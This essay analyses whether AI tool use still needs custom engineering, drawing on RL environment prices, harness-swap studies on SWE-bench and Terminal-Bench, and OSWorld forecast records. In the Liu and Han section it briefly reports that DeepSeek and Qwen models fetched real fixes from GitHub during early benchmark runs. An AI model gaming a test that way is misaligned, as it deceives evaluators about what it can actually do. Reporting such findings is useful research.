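Amodei and Sutskever agree that models need far more data than people do. Amodei calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter, while Sutskever considers it fundamental. Published experiments offer some support for both views. WebExplorer, the small model trained for web research, got worse at using medical records, much as Sutskever would expect. Models trained on many simulated apps improved on tasks that combined several unfamiliar apps, which fits Amodei's view better.

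If Sutskever is right about the influence of tests, a model's scores should drop when researchers replace a public benchmark with new tasks of equal difficulty. A large collection of environments could then still be narrow, because its builders had all copied the same few tests.

Nathan Lambert rejects the comparison with people altogether. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* answers an earlier essay in which Patel complained that models did a mediocre job of editing transcripts and couldn't improve with feedback as an employee would. Lambert compares language models to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which developers now want to turn into a Boeing 737 instead of trying to build a bird. He expects language models to learn continually, though not in the way humans do, and thinks larger systems with better access to context will end up with much the same ability.

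This answers the Sutton objection well, since training can be useful without resembling human learning. It answers Patel's complaint about cost less well, because a lab that needs a new environment for every program has to pay for each one, whether or not the model learns like a person.

### Paying with computation or with people's time

In the May 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, whether labs would have to spend a decade building a bespoke environment for every skill. Douglas treated this as a question of how labs spend their money. He said that a lab can pay people to break a task into steps and give feedback on each one, or it can reward only the final result and let the model keep trying until it succeeds, which takes less human work and more computation. The best mix depends on the task and on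 how much the model already knows.

Douglas said that labs were then spending more on computation than on people. He inferred this because the chipmaker Nvidia had far more revenue than Scale AI, a supplier of human-made training data.

His colleague Trenton Bricken added that people need demonstrations too, since someone who opens Photoshop for the first time will probably look for a video of another person using it. Patel objected that models surely get far more than one demonstration of each task. Bricken replied that larger models learn from fewer examples, but Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models learn as efficiently as humans.

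Mechanize, a company that builds environments, has estimated the computation side of this trade-off. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize argues that computation and good tasks are complements, so a lab that saves money on a badly made task wastes the computation it uses to train on that task. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion. A lab that runs its own models may also pay less than $15 per million tokens.

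The human work costs a similar amount. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered interviews and written answers from 18 people at labs and environment companies, and several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Experts at Mercor, a large supplier of training data, earn $111 an hour on average, according to the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. At that rate, the price of a task would buy between 2 and 18 hours of an expert's time. Experts probably spend less time than that on each task, because the price also has to cover engineers, checking and profit.

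### What the labs buy

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

One replica can support hundreds of tasks. At these prices, 200 tasks cost between $40,000 and $400,000, so the tasks for an ordinary website cost more than the replica.

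Industry-wide spending on environments is hard to estimate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on research computation in 2026.

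Revenue figures for suppliers are larger but cover much more than environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article relaying The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. It reports that about 91% came from model developers and that contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue. Much of the contractors' work is judging models' answers. Mercor expanded its environment business only in July 2026, when it bought the builder Deeptune, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that there is no separate estimate for environments in this sum either.

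Growing revenue shows that labs are buying more human work in total, but it doesn't show whether a new tool is getting cheaper to add. Labs could be covering more kinds of tasks while needing less work for each one.

### From single applications to generated variety

Many early purchases were copies of particular products. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 environment companies and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. But labs already wanted to cover more fields, as well as more tasks in each field.

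In programming, task creation is now mostly automated. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe the pipeline behind the benchmark SWE-rebench, which they expect labs to imitate. It starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. A language model writes installation instructions for each suitable candidate, and software checks that some tests fail before the change and pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original number. People designed the pipeline once instead of designing each task. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

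Training environments for office software have developed more slowly. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, often in copies of real applications. Their main difficulty was keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew. One lab researcher complained that builders often used AI to write websites so buggy that they were useless for training.

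In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* still described a market in clones of individual applications. To teach a model to make better slides, for example, a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading criteria. ChinaTalk says that when a model suddenly starts working well in Slack or Google Docs, it's because the developer trained it there. But the clones lose value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a model such as GPT-6 Astra create a slide-making environment.

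Labs now buy a wider range of training environments, and generated tasks are common in programming, but labs still buy environments that each cover a single application. Most of the evidence comes from suppliers and analysts, who see only part of what labs build in-house.

In July 2025, Mechanize predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that models would be trained across thousands of diverse environments, and that this would let them adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. One way to create such environments is to have models recreate existing programs, using the original program's behaviour as the standard for correctness. But Mechanize acknowledges that writing good tests for this still takes substantial engineering effort.

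Generating more environments doesn't necessarily make them more varied. *some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* argues that generated environments have to be both realistic and diverse. A tidy simulation with one broken part is poor preparation for a real system in which a dozen services depend on each other and fail in different ways, and ten million versions of that simulation would mostly teach the same thing.

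### The case missing from the dilemma

Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that training on many tools greatly reduces the human work needed for each further tool without eliminating it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first tool takes 1,000 hours of human work and each doubling of the number of tools cuts the work for the next one by 30%. The thousandth tool would then take about 29 hours. In that case, the early environments were worth building even though the model still can't learn a new tool entirely by itself.

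The current evidence fits this case better than either half of the dilemma. Anthropic's customers define most of the tools that Claude calls, and they don't build a training environment for each one. Yet Claude is more reliable with the few tools whose exact format it was trained on, and the small models trained in DIVE still failed most tasks with unfamiliar office apps. This evidence suggests that training partly transfers to new tools, but it doesn't show how quickly the work per tool is falling.

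The purchases are also weaker evidence of poor generalisation than Patel suggests. A model might be able to work out Excel from its documentation, but doing so again for each of millions of users would waste time and tokens. Training it on Excel once would be cheaper, so a lab could sensibly buy an Excel environment even for a model that generalises well. Purchases of environments for obscure programs would be better evidence of poor generalisation, because few users would benefit from the training.

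Patel's conclusion about AGI could still be right. A model that can use new tools with little extra engineering would fulfill the forecast about tools, but it may still be unable to pick up a company's unwritten habits over six months.

### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct measure is the number of human hours needed to reach a fixed success rate on one more tool. Researchers would choose tools released after a model's training ended and set a target, such as completing 90% of tasks, with a limit on computation per task. They would then count all the hours people spent on descriptions, examples, environments, graders and control rules.

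Repeating this with each generation of models would show the trend. The scale-plus-training claim would be right if the hours fell to roughly the time it takes to write decent documentation, and the engineering claim would be right if they stayed high. The answer may depend on the target success rate, since a description might be enough for 60% while 99% still required a dedicated environment.

A lab could also train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same environments, leaving Excel out for one copy, and compare them on Excel tasks. If the difference in their scores shrank as the number of other environments grew, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's forecast. Prices can't replace either test, because they also reflect shortages of experts and the cost of exclusive rights.

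If models build their own training environments, the human hours spent on each tool could fall almost to zero while a model still needed thousands of practice attempts with each new program. That would fulfill the forecast, which is about human design work, but it wouldn't answer the objection that Patel attributes to Sutton, because a person doesn't need thousands of attempts to learn a spreadsheet. Researchers should report the number of practice attempts alongside the human hours.

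## How much the software around the model still adds

According to the engineering claim, people will also need to keep working on the harness as models improve. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving one model the same tasks in different harnesses.

### From a command loop to a full product

mini-SWE-agent is close to the simplest harness possible. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, puts it at about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is a command line. The loop is the one from the calculator example, except that the model writes commands, perhaps to list a project's files or run its tests. It ends when the model says it has finished or reaches a limit. SWE-bench uses this harness for a leaderboard that compares models on equal terms.

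Full products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode run the same loop but add separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. They also compact the conversation, shortening the older parts when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent can't do this, so a long attempt ends when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the instructions and tool descriptions each harness sends with every step come to 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

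Small design choices can decide whether a run succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) gives two examples. If the command line has no time limit, a command that hangs gives the model no information. A feature meant to stop a model that is stuck in a loop can end the run before the model has corrected a malformed call.

### Brown's forecast and Zhang's

In the June 2025 Latent Space interview, Noam Brown of OpenAI called harnesses a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". He gave them as an example of things that will "eventually be washed away by scale".

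Brown drew on what had happened with reasoning models. Before they existed, engineers built systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate careful reasoning. Reasoning models could do this from a single question, and in many ways the extra software made their results worse. Brown expected the harnesses that people were building around reasoning models to become unnecessary too. When people began testing models on Pokémon with elaborate harnesses, he wanted to test OpenAI's o3 without one. It didn't get very far, but he thought the right response was to make the model better at everything.

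He advised developers not to spend six months on a harness that the next model might make useless. He was more positive about collecting data for reinforcement learning, because developers can reuse it to train later models.

The precedent covers only part of what a harness does. The GPT-4o systems guided the model's thinking, which a model can learn to do in its own text. But some software still has to run the model's commands, however capable the model becomes. Brown's forecast, for which he gave no date, is therefore best read as a claim about guidance. It implies that a strong model should do as well in a simple loop that only runs its commands as in a full product.

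Alex Zhang made nearly the opposite forecast in *Language models will be Scaffolds* (February 2026). He expects the language models of the near future to be what researchers now call scaffolds, or harnesses. He still believes in scaling, but he thinks today's models are so good that the usual ways of using them waste much of their ability, and that a clever harness can therefore produce a leading system without expensive training. His own example is the Recursive Language Model, in which a network works inside a programming session and can call itself.

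Zhang's forecast gives less support to the engineering claim than its title suggests. His scaffold is the same for every task, and he wants to train models to use it, so people wouldn't have to do new work for each tool. But he and Brown would expect different results from an experiment that swapped harnesses. If Zhang is right, a well-designed harness should clearly beat a plain loop even with a strong model.

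*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports an early test of SPELL, a harness that lets the model program its own execution instead of following a fixed loop. With GPT-5.4, SPELL solved 36 of 80 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, while mini-SWE-agent solved 44. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults, SPELL solved 171 and mini-SWE-agent solved 168, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence against Zhang's forecast, although it also involves training models for the new harness.

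### Swapping the harness and changing nothing

Even in the same harness, a model solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time it runs. Most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, which made it impossible to tell the effect of the harness from luck. To measure both, Liu and Han of Shandong University ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated some runs without changing anything.

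The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted the other 447 usable tasks. The researchers blocked internet access because in early runs 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub.

On the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The larger set allowed a more precise comparison of success rates:

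| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) |

The DeepSeek row averages two runs, and the Opus row covers the 391 tasks that Opus completed in all three harnesses. The full product beat the 100-line loop by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is good evidence for Brown's forecast, at least for fixing software.

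The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. Responses hit Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best harness on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart.

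With Opus 5.5, Claude Code's 2-point lead isn't statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made. But if the lead is real, it cuts the failure rate by more than a quarter, from 6.9% to 4.9%, which would matter to someone who wants to leave the model unattended. The benchmark also leaves little room for a larger lead, because the model already scores 93% on it.

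Liu and Han also tested the slightly older Opus 5 with parts of Claude Code removed. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line, or going back to a release from a year earlier, changed the result by no more than one task out of 45. A year of product development therefore made no visible difference to accuracy, although a set of 45 tasks can reliably show only large effects.

### Opposite effects behind a small average

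*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models do better in harnesses built for them by their own makers. It used 80 private or newly published programming tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task twice in its maker's harness and twice in deepagents, an open harness that works with any model.

| Model | Maker's harness | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
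|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The intervals are wide enough to hide a useful advantage in either direction. For Opus, the average also conceals two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real software projects (interval −17.2 to −0.8) and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems (+2.6 to +44.7). Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel out:

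(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

A split this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose how to divide the tasks after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed nothing similar and solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

The time limit may also have affected the result. Opus reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts with deepagents and in one attempt with Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32 attempts, it had already written a correct fix, which counted as a success. A user waiting for the model to finish would have seen those 11 attempts as failures.

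### Whether stronger models need less

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, blog post, November 2026) reanalyses a comparison by the business software company Ramp, which ran models on software tasks in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. Of the 13 models in the analysis, the table below shows the three with the largest losses from switching to the generic harness and the three with the smallest. The strength score is an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

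| Model | Strength | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

When moved from their own harnesses to a generic one, the two strongest models lost almost nothing or improved, and the weakest lost a lot. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, though the two are about equally strong. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Terra beat Opus 5.5 when each used its own harness but trailed it by more than 10 points when both used the generic one.

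Across all 13 models, strength explained about 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304). If strength made no difference, a correlation at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in 20 (p = 0.051). The success rates in the table are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 attempts each. With that many attempts, differences of up to about 6 points could be luck. So the three large losses are probably real, but Opus's improvement may not be.

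A larger study, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer trend. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, programming and other general tasks. Models with higher scores varied less in their average score between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

This trend appeared in scores that gave partial credit. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied little across harnesses on those scores, but the share of tasks it fully completed was 9.1 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness but still depend on the harness to finish it.

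In some cases, the harness still makes a difference for top models too. On a security benchmark run by the company Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 rose from the middle of the table to first place, with a score of 29%, when it was moved to the Cursor harness. The previous leader, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, had scored 22.3%.

Older results suggest that the harness used to matter more. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) collected 64 cases in which one model, usually an older one, had scores from two harnesses, and found a median gap of 15.6 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These gaps are much larger than most that Liu and Han found. But they come from public leaderboards with different tasks, and often one of the two harnesses was specialised, so they can't show how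 fast the benefit is shrinking.

### Where the largest gaps come from

Some 2026 studies still report large differences between harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 programming tasks and averaged three runs of each combination. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the solve rate was 24.3 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. In Harness-Bench, which ran each combination only once, the gap for Qwen3.8-27B was 39.2 points.

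One or two harnesses account for much of these gaps. The last column below leaves out the two lowest scores for each model.

| Benchmark | Model | Lowest and highest scores | Gap in points | Gap without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-SWE-Bench | Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5%, 62.8% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | GLM 5.1 | 62.9%, 73.1% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5%, 81.7% | 10.2 | 5.6 |
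| Harness-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9, 65.1 | 39.2 | 6.8 |
| Harness-Bench | GLM-5.3 | 61.8, 70.3 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Harness-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5, 73.1 | 6.6 | 2.1 |

Qwen3.8-27B worked about equally well in five harnesses and badly in two. Leaving out low scores always narrows a gap, but leaving out these two cut it from 39.2 to 6.8. Yao and colleagues traced part of the poor performance to tools that the model couldn't use properly in those two harnesses.

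Comparing the best and worst of seven harnesses also exaggerates the typical difference. If all seven were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still beat the worst by an average of 5.4 points, while two picked at random would differ by an average of only 2.3. So the gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points that Harness-Bench reports for its other nine models could be partly due to chance. When Yao and colleagues used some tasks to choose the best harness for each model, the average score on the remaining tasks changed by less than 0.15 points compared with using one harness for every model, though the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points.

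The most dramatic result in Claw-SWE-Bench came from changing how the harness passed a model's work to the test. In a minimal version, GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers and surrounding context. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches couldn't be applied to the program. When Zheng and colleagues let the model edit the files directly and had software produce the patch, it solved 71.2%. The low score in the minimal version therefore reflected the model's trouble counting lines more than its ability to fix software.

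A harness can also fail when a conversation outgrows the model's context. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis that changed only how a harness shortened old tool results. When there was little room for the conversation, the change raised the number of tasks the model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied one component at a time across four models. It also found that shortening the conversation helped more as space became tighter, mostly because it stopped attempts from running out of room.

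The same study shows why weaker models depend more on the harness. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at writing commands, while models that were good at it did well with just the command line, at a much lower cost. A planning step made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money.

There is less evidence from outside programming. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of the two for another 12%, and chance for 18%. The harness mattered most on a test of remembering facts from earlier sessions, which a model can't do unless some software has stored them.

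### Training inside one harness

A model may also do badly in an unfamiliar harness because it has learned to work in a different one. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b called tools from its training even when the prompt didn't mention any. OpenAI hadn't published those tools or its harness, so Mavrin worked out what the tools were and built a harness that used the model's original message format. The model then scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 60.7% OpenAI had reported. Liu and Han cite another study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

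This could explain why GPT-6.1 Terra lost so much in Ramp's test, since OpenAI trains some models on sessions that match its own software. But Harness-Bench's results don't fit that explanation well. None of the three GPT-5.6 models got its best general-task score in Codex, and two of them did worse there than in five of the six other harnesses.

Extra tools can also make models perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of 20 requests on the same software project. None completed more chains in any of three richer harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was up to 29 points lower in the richer harnesses, and it broke existing features more often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent results in two of the three harnesses.

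Training may also explain why a bare command line works so well. The loop is generic, but the command line is among the tools models have practised most. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to use a particular shell format. The coding comparisons therefore show that strong models need little help with a familiar tool. They are much weaker evidence about programs a model has never seen, which are the subject of the scale-plus-training claim.

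### The same score at a different price

A harness can change the cost of a task even when it doesn't change accuracy. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved hard task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in accuracy. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

A harness that sends less text at each step can still use more tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step resends the whole conversation, so mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens.

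Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger difference in token use. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode harness used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 41 times as many as the 28,000 used by Goose. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and the interval for even the largest gap reached zero (−18.0 to 0.0).

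Goose's figure is hard to believe because it works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few to hold the conversation so far, let alone the list of project files that Goose loads at the start. Its count probably leaves out text that the harness sends again each turn, while OpenCode's includes it. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports only a single total, but they consider the ratio robust.

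Such mistakes are easy to make, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and each harness reports that text differently. Arjmandi's first version counted this text twice for deepagents and estimated that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, but some records are missing, so it is uncertain which harness costs more.

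### What models absorb, and what stays outside

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (Dan McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which models learn to do what the harness did for them and engineers then delete that part of the harness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task after the harness had compacted its conversation. The team behind Claude Code recently deleted 80% of its standing instructions. Both examples fit Brown's forecast, although a model that works well with compacted conversations still needs software to manage them.

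But McAteer also reports a result that looks more like Zhang's. OpenAI changed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the model's earlier reasoning and compact long conversations. The model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The plain setup had evidently kept a strong model from using much of its ability. However, neither change was specific to a game, so developers can make them once and use them for any long task. The result is a reason to build a good general harness, but it is little evidence that each new tool will need its own.

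McAteer expects permissions to remain outside the model, however capable it becomes. A rule that a person must approve every payment does not work if the model can approve payments itself.

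## Computer use: forecasts with dates and numbers

A person can use a spreadsheet, a bank's website and a photo editor with the same screen, mouse and keyboard. Models usually need programmers to write an interface for each tool and describe it in the prompt. A model that can operate a screen needs only that one interface, and can in principle use a new program without anyone writing a connector. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, TechRadar concluded that businesses won't necessarily need custom interfaces to automate parts of their work.

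The loop is the same as for the calculator. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The harness performs the action and sends the next screenshot. Nobody has to describe the spreadsheet program to the model, but the model has to find the right button in an image. A job that takes one call through a programming interface may also take dozens of clicks.

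Success at this would be strong evidence against the engineering claim, but weaker evidence if labs had trained the model on copies of the same programs, as they do for popular websites and office software.

### What OSWorld measures

Most of the numerical forecasts refer to OSWorld, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. Software scores each attempt by the final state of the machine, regardless of the steps the model took.

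The human baseline is 72.4%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it comes from computer science students, who completed 267 of the tasks and typically took about two minutes on each. The students had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the software before, so a model that matches them is about as good as a capable beginner.

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found that the benchmark tests clicking less than its name suggests. About 15% of the tasks need only a command line. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task, for example, is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of Python can do. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when its harness had no tool for running code.

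This makes OSWorld a weaker test of vision and mouse control. But choosing to use a program instead of the mouse is also tool use, and Claude does so without a hand-written rule.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. For example, one car rental task counts a search as correct only if the pickup time is noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Another 10% or so depend on live websites. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, that changed most of the tasks, and the lab has kept editing them since. Scores from before and after that date are only roughly comparable.

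### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed people's forecasts of end-of-2025 benchmark scores from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

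| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain in points | Actual gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 33.0 | 25.9 |

Even this optimistic group underestimated progress in computer use. The organisers first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, both above the forecast. The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, was too high.

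Their written reasons help explain the difference. Those who gave low forecasts for OSWorld thought it required a good understanding of images, which language models often lacked. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight, because models can do so much of OSWorld without the screen. For SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters argued that labs were working hard on it. While the survey was open, OpenAI also announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%, and some people expected the remaining gap to close quickly.

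Labs' priorities may have mattered too. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel that labs were putting coding first because it was more valuable and easier to train. If so, computer use had more easy gains left.

The forecasters were at least aware of their uncertainty. Of the 127 valid ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the OSWorld result, about 86% did contain it. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) drew only ten forecasters, but their median of 70.8% was closer to the result than the larger group's central estimate.

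### AI 2027's two numbers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, describes how AI might reach superintelligence during 2027. It forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 and 80% around the end of 2025. When the scenario was published, OpenAI's Operator held the record with 38%.

In July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found that the record was only 45.2%. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. The table below uses that date and the scores in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list of verified results.

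| Forecast | Due | Best score by then | First system to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | End of August 2025 | 60.8% | Agent S3, with 69.9% on 4 October 2025 |
| 80% | End of December 2025 | 72.6% | Holo3, with 80.4% on 20 April 2026 |

Both forecasts were too early, the first by about five weeks and the second by less than four months. After the scenario came out, the field took 184 days to pass 65% instead of the predicted 150, and 382 days to pass 80% instead of the predicted 272, which is 82% and 71% of the predicted speed.

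These scores come from the corrected version of OSWorld, but *AI 2027* referred to the original. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treats the two as interchangeable and concludes that the August forecasts came true a few weeks late. A commenter objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the corrected version, which suggested that the corrected version was easier. But Operator's score fell from 38% to 31%. Because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, it is unclear how late the forecasts would have been on the original tasks.

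In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario. It estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. It doesn't single out OSWorld, but it calls progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". It had forecast 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. So computer use was also behind schedule, but it kept up better than coding did on SWE-bench Verified.

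### Who set the records

These forecasts don't directly test whether tool use needs custom engineering, because any kind of system could fulfil them. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which uses the survey's criteria, counts the best score "across any method" and explicitly allows scaffolding. A score would therefore count even if it came from building an elaborate control system around an unchanged model.

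Much of the progress in 2025 came from such systems. CoAct-1, the leader in August, divided the work between software that operated the screen and software that wrote programs. The 72.6% score used to settle the survey came from Simular's Agent S3, which used two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It made ten attempts at each task and chose one of them. With Opus 4.5 and a single attempt per task, it averaged 66.0%.

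The market's rules exclude systems that make several attempts and let the benchmark's own grader pick the best, since the students had no such help. One trader on Manifold checked Agent S3's ten attempts against this rule and concluded they were allowed, because the system chose among them without access to the grader. Under the rules, a system also can't cost more to run than a person would be paid for the same task. At $30 an hour, two minutes of work is worth $1, so the ten attempts could cost at most 10 cents each on average. The traders didn't cite Agent S3's cost.

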